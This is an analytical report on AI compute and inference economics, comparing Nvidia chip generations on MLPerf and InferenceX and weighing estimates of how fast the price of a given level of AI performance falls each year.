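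In its November 2025 training round, MLCommons found that gains on two generative AI tests had outpaced Moore's law, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (2025). But entrants choose how many chips to use, so a faster time may only reflect more chips. In the same round, Nvidia trained Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, 2.7 times as fast as before. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* attributes this to twice the scale and to 4-bit training. Doubling the number of GPUs accounts for a factor of up to 2, which leaves a gain of about 1.35 times per GPU.

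Adding more chips can by itself speed up training greatly. In a 2026 test that adapts an existing 70-billion-parameter model, eight GPUs from Nvidia's GB300 system took 5.6 minutes and 512 took 24 seconds, Wccftech reported, so 64 times as many chips made the job 14 times as fast. Larger jobs use added chips more efficiently. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that four times as many Rubin GPUs cut the training time for DeepSeek-V3 from 16 minutes to about four.

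Comparisons at equal chip counts give much smaller gains. The GB300 uses Blackwell Ultra GPUs, while the older GB200 uses the original Blackwell. On the 70-billion-parameter test, the GB300 was 1.40 times as fast as the GB200 when each used eight GPUs, but only 1.15 times as fast when each used 32. Nvidia's largest speedup in the round was 1.6 times, slightly more than the 1.5-fold increase in the chip's peak 4-bit speed.

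Rubin entered MLPerf's training tests in November 2026, a year after Blackwell Ultra. On seven tests, NVIDIA (2026) reports per-GPU performance 1.4 to 2 times that of the Blackwell Ultra GB300, with a median of 1.5. Rubin's peak dense 4-bit throughput is 2.3 times the GB300's, so none of the tests showed the full gain. A 1.5-fold gain in a year is 1.2 times the speed of Moore's law.

Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, estimate that a Rubin GPU costs $3.57 an hour to own and run, about 1.5 times the $2.36 for a GB300 GPU. At the median gain, a dollar therefore buys about as much training on Rubin as on the GB300. On DeepSeek-V3, where Rubin did best, it buys about a third more. Rubin's software is new, though, and Nvidia says later runs on three of the tests were already faster. MLCommons has not verified those runs.

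### New software on old chips

SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an independent inference benchmark that was called InferenceMAX until early 2026. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that the benchmark continuously retests hundreds of chips with popular open-source software. The results can therefore show how much faster the same hardware becomes over time.

Such gains can come quickly. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows that running the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Nvidia's B300 and GB300 became 56% cheaper after 2 October 2026, so the same chips now produce 2.3 times as many tokens per dollar. On AMD's MI355X, the cost fell 40% after 12 October.

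Competition drives some of this work. Google's TPU v7, a chip built for AI, matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 per dollar on the Qwen3.5 model. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026), in *The Iron(wood) Throne*, report that Nvidia then had engineers and AI agents retuning its software at night and on weekends. Nvidia's first new entry was still 1.64 times worse per dollar than Google's across most of the range, even though it used 4-bit numbers and Google's used 8-bit ones.

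These improvements complicate comparisons between chip generations. If a company tests its new chip today and compares the result with the old chip's from a year ago, the comparison credits the new chip with a year of software improvements that would also run on the old one.

### Nvidia's "30 times" for the GB200

In March 2024, Nvidia introduced the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, and said it would run a very large language model 30 times as fast as the H100. This was a projection, and Nvidia specified the conditions in a footnote. The model had 1.8 trillion parameters. Each user submitted 32,768 tokens of text, waited up to five seconds for the first token, and then received 20 tokens per second.

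Nvidia compared the rack with nine servers of eight H100s each, so both sides had 72 GPUs and the 30-fold gain is per GPU. But the rack used 4-bit numbers, while the H100s used 8-bit numbers, the smallest format they support. The blog post *GB200推理性能的三十倍提升如何得来?* (2024) attributes a factor of 2 in the gain to this difference.

A B200's dense 4-bit peak is about five times an H100's dense 8-bit peak, which leaves a factor of 6 to explain. Much of that comes from faster links between GPUs. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only a few of its many parts. Those parts are spread over many GPUs, so tokens constantly travel between chips. The 72 GPUs in the rack share one fast network, whereas Nvidia connected the H100 servers over InfiniBand, which is slower. For Blackwell GPUs, the connection between servers carries an eighteenth as much data per GPU as the one inside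 the rack, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*.

InferenceX includes a similar test with another model, DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Both sides of each comparison use 8-bit numbers, with about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The table shows the GB200's gain over the H100 and over the H200, a version of the H100 with the same processor but more and faster memory.

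| Compared with | Tokens per second for each user | Gain per GPU | Gain per watt | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 54 | 11 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
| H100 | 77 | 26 | 19 | 16 |
| H100 | 100 | 32 | 23 | 20 |
| H200 | 65 | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| H200 | 99 | 6.4 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| H200 | 133 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

Nvidia's number was achievable without 4-bit arithmetic, but at five times the response speed given in Nvidia's footnote. At 54 tokens per second, the gain per GPU was only 11-fold. The gains per watt and per dollar are smaller because each GPU in the rack uses more power and costs more to own. Both still beat Moore's law. Even a 7.2-fold gain per dollar over the two years of a typical generation is a factor of 2.7 a year, nearly three times the speed of Moore's law.

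The size of the gain depends heavily on the choice of the H100 as the baseline. Against the H200, which Nvidia had announced four months before it made the claim, the gain is about 6-fold instead of about 30-fold. Results for the B200, which comes in servers of eight, allow the 32-fold gain to be split into three steps. All four figures are for roughly 100 tokens per second per user.

| Hardware | Main change | Tokens per second per GPU | Gain from the step before |
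|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | | 149 | |
| H200 | More and faster memory | 746 | 5.0 |
| B200 | New chip with two dies | 1,429 | 1.9 |
| GB200 NVL72 | 72 GPUs on one fast network instead of 8 | 4,728 | 3.3 |

The new chip contributed the least of the three. Memory contributed the most, probably because the model is so large. Eight H100s together have 640 gigabytes of memory, less than the 671 gigabytes of weights, so a single server can't hold the model. Eight H200s can hold it with memory left over. A smaller model that fits comfortably on H100s should show a much smaller gain.

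The factor for the rack may be too high. Some systems use one group of GPUs to read prompts and another to write answers, and SemiAnalysis warns that it then divides the output by the number of GPUs in only one group. But in a 4-bit test where both systems split the work this way, the rack produced up to 4.4 times as much output per GPU as the B200.

Results elsewhere vary widely. Foster reports in *Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 Supercomputer Achieves 2.7× Faster Inference on DeepSeek V2* that the GB200 had at most 2.7 times the H100's throughput in an early test by the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models. By February 2026, with better software and 4-bit numbers on Blackwell, InferenceX showed gains of up to about 100 times at high response speeds and 9.7 to 65 times per dollar, according to a summary on the forum SemiWiki.

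The newer racks are also better at running AI agents, which work in long sessions. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that in AgentPerf, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, the GB300 ran 57.5 agents per GPU and the H200 ran 1.4. The gain per watt was 24-fold, more than the "up to 20x" that NVIDIA advertised.

Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Blackwell platform sets new performance benchmark in MLPerf Inference v5.0* reports a different 30-fold gain for the same rack, in token throughput. It compares the whole 72-GPU rack with a server that has eight H200s. Most of the gain comes from having nine times as many GPUs, and the gain per GPU was about 3.3-fold.

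### Cheaper tokens on Vera Rubin

In early 2026 Nvidia said Vera Rubin would produce up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell, at a tenth of the cost per token. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, reported the first measurements in July. Running DeepSeek R1 at about 150 tokens per second per user, a pre-production Rubin rack produced ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell GB200 rack.

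However, CoreWeave's GB200 result was from 2025, and CoreWeave says the GB200's speed improved substantially in the months after installation. Ibarra and colleagues compared the Rubin figures, which they had not verified, with Blackwell results from July 2026.

| Rubin compared with | Tokens per second for each user | Gain per megawatt | Gain per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 with 2025 software | 150 | 10 | nearly 8 |
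| GB200, July 2026 | up to 100 | | 1.5 |
| GB200, July 2026 | 200 to 250 | | 3 |
| GB300, July 2026 | up to 100 | nearly 2 | |
| GB300, July 2026 | 200 | 4 | |
| GB300, July 2026 | 300 | 5.4 | 5 |

On this test, Rubin matched Nvidia's claimed gain per megawatt only when compared with results from old software, and it never cut the cost to a tenth. Its 1.5-fold gain per dollar over the GB200 at ordinary speeds is less than Moore's law would give in two years, while its gain at 200 tokens per second is more. The gains at 300 tokens per second are high mainly because the GB300 can barely run that fast. Only Rubin can run at 350 tokens per second, at a cost of $4.18 per million output tokens. That advantage can't be expressed as a ratio, but it is useful to customers who will pay for speed.

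In August, Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) claimed much larger gains, with up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 and a 35-fold lower cost per token. Nvidia ran the test itself at 160 tokens per second per user, using an InferenceX workload that replays long coding-agent sessions. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed the results.

The latest measurements come from MLPerf Endpoints, a test of finished models that MLCommons announced in March 2026. MLCommons (2026) wanted a benchmark closer to real use, partly because new models now appear too fast for a six-month testing cycle. The benchmark runs models on coding and office tasks and checks the quality of their work. NVIDIA (2026) published a comparison on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, with each user getting at least 50 tokens per second.

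| | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Requests at once | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, total | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second for each user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Power (kilowatts) | 60 | 100.9 |

Rubin's output was 28 times the GB300's per GPU and 11 times per kilowatt. At the hourly costs that Ibarra and colleagues estimate, Rubin costs about $114 an hour to run and the GB300 about $113, so Rubin's tokens were about 19 times cheaper. That is well above the tenfold reduction Nvidia promised at the start of the year, but only about half of what it claimed in August.

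The Rubin result is provisional, because MLCommons had not verified it when Nvidia published. The GB300 also ran in very unfavorable conditions. It handled one request per GPU, compared with Rubin's 32, so it could hardly share the work of reading weights between users. Either the GB300 can't serve more people at that speed, or nobody had tuned it well for this model. Across the three models in the test, Nvidia puts Rubin's gain per kilowatt at 5 to 10 times.

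Ibarra and colleagues had expected Rubin's faster memory to help more on long agent sessions and very large models than on DeepSeek R1. That could explain part of the difference between the July and November results. Neither set of results covers work such as overnight document processing, where nobody is waiting for an answer and the provider can fill every GPU with requests. The closest evidence is the slow end of the July comparison, where the GB200's tokens cost about 1.5 times as much as Rubin's.

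## How fast is a fixed level of AI performance getting cheaper?

The price of a fixed level of performance reflects every way of making an AI answer cheaper, from better chips to smaller models. To measure it, researchers choose a benchmark and a score, then track the price of the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date. Sam Altman said this price falls tenfold a year.

### From a score to a price

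Epoch AI applied the method to six benchmarks in 2025. It listed each model that reached a chosen score more cheaply than any previously released model had. The table shows the list for GPT-4's score of 33% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. The prices are averages that count three input tokens for every output token.

| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Its score | Price per million tokens |
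|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 33% | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | 36% | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | 33% | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | 53% | $0.12 |

The price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or about 27-fold per year. Epoch AI reported 40-fold per year because its trend line, fitted to all six prices, runs from $53 to $0.08. The decline was uneven, so neither rate describes it well. The price fell 12-fold in the week between Mistral Large and Claude 3 Haiku, then barely moved after May. The required score is also low, since guessing on every four-option question would score about 25%.

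Prices per token can mislead when models write answers of different lengths. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and buyers pay for that text too. Suppose an older model charges $10 per million tokens and uses 500 tokens on a question, while a newer reasoning model charges $2 per million and uses 10,000. The newer model's tokens cost a fifth as much, but its answer costs four times as much (2 cents instead of half a cent). Epoch AI left reasoning models out of its 2025 study for this reason. Most later studies use the cost per question, which is the number of tokens used multiplied by the price per token.

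### Thirteen times a year

The largest recent estimate comes from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI that covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 47% a quarter. At that rate, about 8% of the original cost (0.53⁴) remains after a year, a 13-fold fall.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the cost of reaching a given score fell faster on mathematics than on games, and much faster for scores that models had only just reached.

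| Scores covered | Fall per quarter | Annual factor | Months to halve | Speed relative to Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five benchmarks | 47% | 13 | 3.2 | 7.4 |
| Games | 39–43% | 7–10 | 3.6–4.3 | 5.6–6.6 |
| Mathematics | 50–52% | 16–19 | 2.8–3.0 | 8.0–8.5 |
| Any score, when first reached | 66% | 75 | 1.9 | 12.5 |
| Any score, two years later | 32% | 4.7 | 5.4 | 4.5 |

Roodman and Bye say prices fall half as fast after two years. That is true of the quarterly percentages, but in log rates the fall is only a little over a third as fast. They suggest that prices fall faster at first because the first company to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up and the technology improves. The figure of 13 times a year is an average over new and old scores, so a study with more old scores would find a slower fall.

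In their main example, the price fell much faster than average. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question. By Epoch AI's unrounded figures, this is a 725-fold drop, or at least 81-fold a year. At a steady 13-fold a year, the price would have dropped only 47-fold in 18 months. Even if the rate had started at 75-fold a year and slowed evenly to 4.7-fold over two years, the price would have dropped about 140-fold in the first 18 months.

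Other prices fell in steps. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, costs changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026). An annual rate fitted to such data depends heavily on whether the data end before or after the drop.

Roodman and Bye also say the pace has held for five years, but the evidence from before 2023 is less detailed. Epoch AI's older price list fits the claim reasonably well. The price of matching GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from $60 per million tokens in November 2021 to $0.07 in October 2024, a factor of about 10.5 per year.

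Exams and puzzles are a narrow sample of what people use AI for. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post from a neuroscience software company, uses a broader index from Artificial Analysis, in which multi-step agent tasks count for 34% and coding for 24%. A level of performance that cost $1.22 per task in February cost $0.022 by August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. A few good months are a poor basis for an annual rate, since compounding this drop over a year would give a fall of more than 3,000-fold. The same post puts the fall over a full year at about 30-fold.

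### What does "six times faster than compute" mean?

Roodman and Bye calculate that the price of AI has fallen four times faster than that of DNA sequencing, six times faster than that of computing, 18 times faster than that of lithium batteries, and 54 times faster than that of electricity in the century up to 1973. "Six times faster" could mean either that the factor by which the price falls each year is six times as large or that the logarithm of the price falls six times as fast.

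The battery comparison shows that the figure of 18 is a ratio of log rates. TechSpot reports that the cost of batteries fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which is a factor of 1.15 a year, or a log rate of 0.14. AI's annual factor of 13 gives a log rate of 2.56, about 18 times as large. If 18 were a ratio of annual factors, the factor for batteries would be 13/18, or 0.72, and batteries would have become more expensive every year.

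The computing figure fits the same reading. A sixth of 2.56 is 0.43, so the computing a dollar bought grew by a factor of 1.53 a year. Over the series' 61 years, from 1940 to 2001, this compounds to a factor of about 200 billion, and TechSpot gives the total as hundreds of billions. The price of a fixed AI score therefore halves six times in the time computing took to halve in price once.

The series stops in 2001, when Dennard scaling still held, so Roodman and Bye are comparing AI with computing in its best decades. The result is similar with recent AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that their performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. By that estimate, AI prices have fallen 6.4 times as fast as the price of computing. With Epoch's older estimate of 30% a year, the ratio is nearly 10.

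### Why earlier estimates run from 3 to 900

*Research and Development* (2025), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, reports that the price of using a model that matches GPT-3.5's score on MMLU fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The chapter calls this a more than 280-fold reduction "in approximately 18 months", but Epoch AI's list dates the two prices to 30 November 2022 and 3 October 2024, about 22 months apart. Over 22 months, the price fell by a factor of about 22 a year, compared with 43 a year if the fall had taken 18 months.

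Much of that fall came in the first three months. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2, a tenth of the earlier price. From then on, the price fell by a factor of about 8 per year.

Epoch AI's 2025 study found that the price of a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, with a median of 50. The extremes differ mainly in how long and how recent a period they cover. The price of matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on a coding test fell 27-fold in 18 months, or 9-fold a year. The 900-fold rate is for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond and is based on four prices within seven months. The median rose to 200 when Epoch AI excluded data from before 2024, but Epoch AI warned that the fastest declines might not last. The 2026 average of 13 suggests that they didn't last, although the newer study measures cost per question and includes reasoning models.

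Measuring price per question instead of per token explains only part of the difference. Epoch AI checked six of its 2025 trends both ways and found similar rates. Where the two measures differed most, the price fell by a factor of 400 a year per token and 200 a year per question. The logarithms of these factors differ by only 12%.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, price something slightly different, the expected cost of one correct answer:

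cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt is correct

Cost-of-pass is the expected cost of getting one correct answer, so a model that charges 1 cent per attempt and is right half the time has a cost-of-pass of 2 cents. By this measure, a cheap, unreliable model can compete with an expensive, reliable one, which makes sense if the buyer can tell a right answer from a wrong one. The lowest cost-of-pass fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but by a factor of only 3.23 a year on the harder problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition. Small models drove the gains on basic arithmetic-like tasks, large models on tasks that need knowledge, and reasoning models on hard mathematics. Asking a model many times and taking the most common answer rarely justified its cost.

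### Separating chips, algorithms and competition

None of these rates shows why prices fell. Epoch AI named smaller models and better hardware as likely causes in 2025 but did not estimate their effects. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to. They matched archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens each model used on a benchmark. For each benchmark they then fitted

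ln(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × ln(s / (1 − s)) + b₂ × t

where s is the model's score as a fraction and t is the date in years. The middle term accounts for better models costing more, so b₂ is the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. The annual factor is e^(−b₂).

Their main results use only models on the price-performance frontier, which excludes any model that an earlier one beat on both score and cost. They ran the regression on all of these models, then on only the open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, so competition should keep its price near the cost of running it, and a fall in that price should mostly reflect better technology. To remove the effect of hardware, they divided the rate of price decline by an estimate of how fast chips get cheaper.

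| Benchmark | Models | Annual factor | 90% interval | After removing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, all | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 3.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Frontier, open-weight | 4.6 | 2.2–9.6 | 3.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Every open-weight model | 1.2 | 0.6–2.4 | 0.85 |
| AIME (practice version) | Frontier, all | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 8.2 |
| AIME (practice version) | Frontier, open-weight | 4.7 | 1.9–11.3 | 3.3 |
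| AIME (practice version) | Every open-weight model | 2.7 | 1.4–5.2 | 1.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | Frontier, all | 4.7 | 0.7–32 | 3.3 |

Gundlach and colleagues put the fall in the price of a fixed level of AI performance at a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For open frontier models, the fall is about a factor of 3 a year after adjusting for hardware, which they attribute to better algorithms. The difference between the rates for open models and all models gives a rough estimate of the effect of competition. Each factor's share of the fall is calculated on a logarithmic scale, as it was for Nvidia's thousandfold gain.

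| Cause | GPQA Diamond | Share | AIME | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15 | 9% | 2.49 | 37% |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 21% | 1.43 | 15% |
| Algorithms | 3.22 | 70% | 3.28 | 48% |
| Product | 5.3 | | 11.7 | |

The competition factor is the least certain. The intervals for open models and for all models overlap so much that the true factor could be 1. And if companies with closed models have found better algorithms than they share, this method counts their advantage as competition. However, one piece of evidence points to a price war. Among models that score 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, costs dropped suddenly in the data that included closed models, but not among open models alone.

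In November 2025, open models made up most of the cheap and middle parts of the GPQA frontier, while closed models held the top. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that closed developers face less of a threat from open models than it seems, because their own models are also getting cheaper at each level of performance. The o3 example supports this, since both models in it came from OpenAI.

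The hardware factor depends on how one reads a single estimate. Epoch AI compared the inflation-adjusted prices of GPUs, including their share of a server, and its headline result is that performance per dollar improves about 30% a year, a factor of 1.30. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a 30% fall in price, which is a factor of 1.43. The contribution from algorithms stays at roughly three times a year under either reading. It would be a factor of about 3.5 a year with 1.30, instead of 3.2, and 3.1 with Epoch AI's newer hardware rate of 1.49.

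A more serious problem is that these hardware rates are based on peak throughput, and new systems have sometimes cut inference costs by more than their peak figures imply. For example, the GB200 rack's gain per dollar over the H100 was about 2.7 times a year on one very large model. If every provider had gained that much, algorithms would account for only 1.7 times a year. But the cheapest models on the frontier are usually small, and small models should gain much less from a 72-GPU rack.

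"Algorithms" also covers whatever remains. Gundlach and colleagues include better training data, mixture-of-experts designs, and distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. More efficient serving software would also count. They cite experiments by Saad-Falcon and colleagues that found a similar 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant, but that was the total from 2023 to 2025. It works out to roughly 1.8 times a year, which suggests slower progress than Gundlach and colleagues estimate.

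Measuring only frontier models affects the result even more. Among all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell by a factor of only 1.2 a year, less than should have been expected from hardware improvements alone. Gundlach and colleagues reply that developers often have other goals, such as speed or skills that the benchmark doesn't test. The frontier is the right comparison for a buyer who can switch freely to the cheapest suitable model, but it overstates how fast the typical model improves.

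Better chips explain little of the fall in price under almost any of these assumptions. If only chips had improved, at Epoch AI's rate of 49% a year, an answer that cost $1 would cost 67 cents a year later. By Roodman's average, it costs about 8 cents. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for 16% of that fall, or 10% at the older rate of 30% a year. Even at the GB200's rate of 2.7 times a year, they would account for only 39%.

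### Is Altman's tenfold right?

Altman's rate falls near the middle of the estimates.

| Source | What is priced | Annual factor | Speed relative to Moore's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erol and colleagues | Correct answer, AIME 2024 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run, GPQA Diamond | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Altman | A given level of AI | 10 | 6.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Benchmark run, AIME practice version | 11.7 | 7.1 |
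| Roodman | Question, five benchmarks | 13 | 7.4 |
| Stanford HAI, over 22 months | Token, MMLU | 22 | 8.9 |
| Erol and colleagues | Correct answer, MATH-500 | 24.5 | 9.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 median | Token, six benchmarks | 50 | 11.3 |

Tenfold a year is about right as the average fall in the price of the cheapest model that reaches a given benchmark score, though a little cautious next to Roodman's estimate of 13-fold. It is less accurate for any particular score, because prices fall much faster than that at first and only about two-thirds as fast, in log rates, once that level of performance is two years old. Gundlach and colleagues found the same pattern using a different method, with costs falling 31-fold a year for the highest band of GPQA scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

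The evidence supports Altman's rule better than his example. He said the price per token fell about 150-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. In Epoch AI's list, it fell only fivefold, from $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 to $7.50 for GPT-4o when it came out in May 2024. Altman's figure fits GPT-4o mini, a smaller model that OpenAI released that July at $0.26, or 144 times less than GPT-4. In blind comparisons of chatbot answers, people preferred GPT-4o mini to the original GPT-4, but it scored lower on MMLU. The price of matching GPT-4's score on that test took until February 2025 to fall 208-fold, which is about 17-fold a year and still faster than Altman's rule.

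All of these estimates follow the cheapest models and rely on benchmarks, whose questions sometimes leak into training data. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses prices from across the whole market and finds that, after adjusting for quality, they only about halved each year.

The tenfold rule also doesn't apply to buyers who always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because record scores required larger models and longer reasoning. Higher spending also accounted for much of the progress, since frontier models' scores on GPQA Diamond improved only about half as fast when the cost of the test was held constant.

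## Why do price measures disagree, and what do buyers pay?

Roodman estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Zhu's index of prices across the whole market fell by a factor of only about 1.7 a year, and the prices of individual models hardly fell. All three findings can be right because they concern different prices.

### Following models or following capability

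Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, mostly from archived web pages. The prices are per million tokens for text and code, and the main results cover January 2025 to July 2026.

The simplest method follows each model's own price from month to month, as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics does for software. On this measure, prices fell 7% a year (0.07 in logs), a fifth as fast as Moore's law (0.35 in logs). But AI companies usually release a better model at a similar price instead of repricing an existing one. If a company sells a model for $10 and then adds a much better one for $10, neither price has changed, so this method misses the improvement.

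To capture it, Zhu placed the models on a single scale of capability. No benchmark covers them all, so Zhu combined 4,605 scores from 64 benchmarks, allowing for how hard each one is, much as an examiner might compare students who took different exams. A regression then relates price to capability:

ln(price) = α + β × capability + δ_t

Here β measures how much more a more capable model costs, and δ_t is the price level in month t at constant capability. Economists call this a hedonic regression and have long used the method for computers. The yearly change in δ_t has two parts:

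change in average log price − value of the gain in capability = 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51

The price of the average model on sale rose 7% a year, but at the going rate for capability, the model's improvements would have raised it 79% a year. The quality-adjusted price therefore fell 0.51 a year in logs, or 40%, which is 1.5 times the speed of Moore's law. The 95% interval for the log decline runs from 0.11 to 0.89, so the true rate could be slower than Moore's law.

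Zhu's first version, in August 2026, gave a rate of 0.73, which means prices roughly halved each year. Zhu lowered the rate in November because prices for the final month had come from live web pages instead of archived ones. The index dropped sharply in that final month, although the median price change among the 203 models listed in both July and August was zero.

Half of the decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and the small versions of GPT-5 entered the data. The index didn't fall in the first seven months of 2026.

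### Leaked questions and the spacing of models

If a benchmark's questions leak into training data, a model can score well by remembering the answers. Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Nine had enough data to compare models by release year. On six of those, scores differed by release year in ways that the models' overall capability didn't predict. Leaks would cause this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years. One of the six is GPQA Diamond, which Roodman also used, as did Gundlach and colleagues.

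Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, with a rank correlation of 0.998 (1 would mean an identical order). But it slowed the measured fall in prices under all three of Zhu's methods for handling errors in the capability estimates.

| Treatment of errors in capability | Yearly fall in log price, all benchmarks | Yearly fall without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws around each estimate (main method) | 0.51 | 0.34 |
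| Statistical correction for error | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Estimates taken as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 |

The main method gives the slowest fall in the middle column because random draws weaken the link between capability and price. Its drop from 0.51 to 0.34 could be due to chance, but the drops of 0.40 and 0.51 in the other rows are too large for that. The first version of the paper put the effect at 0.49. Without the six benchmarks, all three estimates are close to the pace of Moore's law.

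The index depends on how far apart the models score, so two scales that rank the models in the same order can give different price declines. Suppose model A costs $1, model B costs $2, and a new model C also costs $2. If one scale scores them 0, 1 and 2, each point doubles the price, so C should cost $4 and its actual price counts as a 50% fall. If another scores them 0, 2 and 3, each point raises the price by only 41%, so C should cost $2.83 and the fall is 29%.

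Similarly, when the six benchmarks were removed from Zhu's data, the average capability of models on sale still rose by about the same amount, but a given difference in capability was associated with a much smaller difference in price. The price difference was about half as large, ignoring uncertainty in the estimates.

Leaked exam questions are a reason to distrust price trends based on one famous test. But they probably don't explain most of the gap between Zhu's rate and Roodman's, because Roodman also found that prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games.

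### Cheaper tokens, same bill

Zhu's index measures price per token, not per task. If a reasoning model's tokens cost a third as much as an older model's, but it uses three times as many for the same task, the buyer pays the same.

*The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of the text reasoning models generated. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, moving up one effort setting raised that share from 76.7% to 85.5%. Higher settings often improved accuracy only slightly.

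Price lists are a poor guide to what a buyer will pay. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites tests in which the model with the lower token price cost more to use in about a third of 336 comparisons. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Google lists two of its Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, at the same token price but says Argon needs fewer tokens per turn. The price of both was due to double on December 1, 2026.

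Token use can also fall. In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain gives an example from FrontierMath. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost. Because the number of tokens fell almost ninefold and the cost only threefold, each token must have cost nearly three times as much. A token price index would therefore have risen even though the buyer's bill fell.

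It isn't clear which effect has been stronger across the market. Zhu first reported that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, but withdrew that result in the November version. Three versions of the per-task index now show annual log changes of +0.31, +0.79 and −0.48, and all three intervals include zero. Zhu had token counts only from the summer of 2026 and had to assume that each model's count had stayed constant. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest models for reaching each score, so they can't confirm or refute the 13-fold rate.

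Even the full cost of running the model is only part of the cost of finished work. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary argued that companies also pay for retries and for people to check the results, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly. If a job takes $1 of AI and $10 of checking, a 13-fold fall in the price of AI makes the job only about 8% cheaper.

### Why the lowest price falls faster

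A single seller can bring down the lowest price. If ten equally good models each cost $10 and one drops to $1, the lowest price falls 90%. An index based on average log prices, like Zhu's, falls only 21%.

Similar models often differ greatly in price. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a study of usage data from Microsoft Azure and the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that open models were 90% cheaper than closed ones of the same measured intelligence. Many buyers still don't choose the cheapest option. The average price they paid per token stayed roughly constant, which is consistent with demand for better models.

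Zhu's index counts every listing equally, including models that few people use. A small check suggests that the equal weighting matters. For 56 models with OpenRouter usage data from 2025, a simpler version of the index fell by 1.94 a year in natural logs without weights and by 3.07 when weighted by tokens used. Those rates are factors of 7 and 22, much closer to Roodman's estimate. But the check covers one year and one marketplace, where switching models is easy, so the whole market may be quite different.

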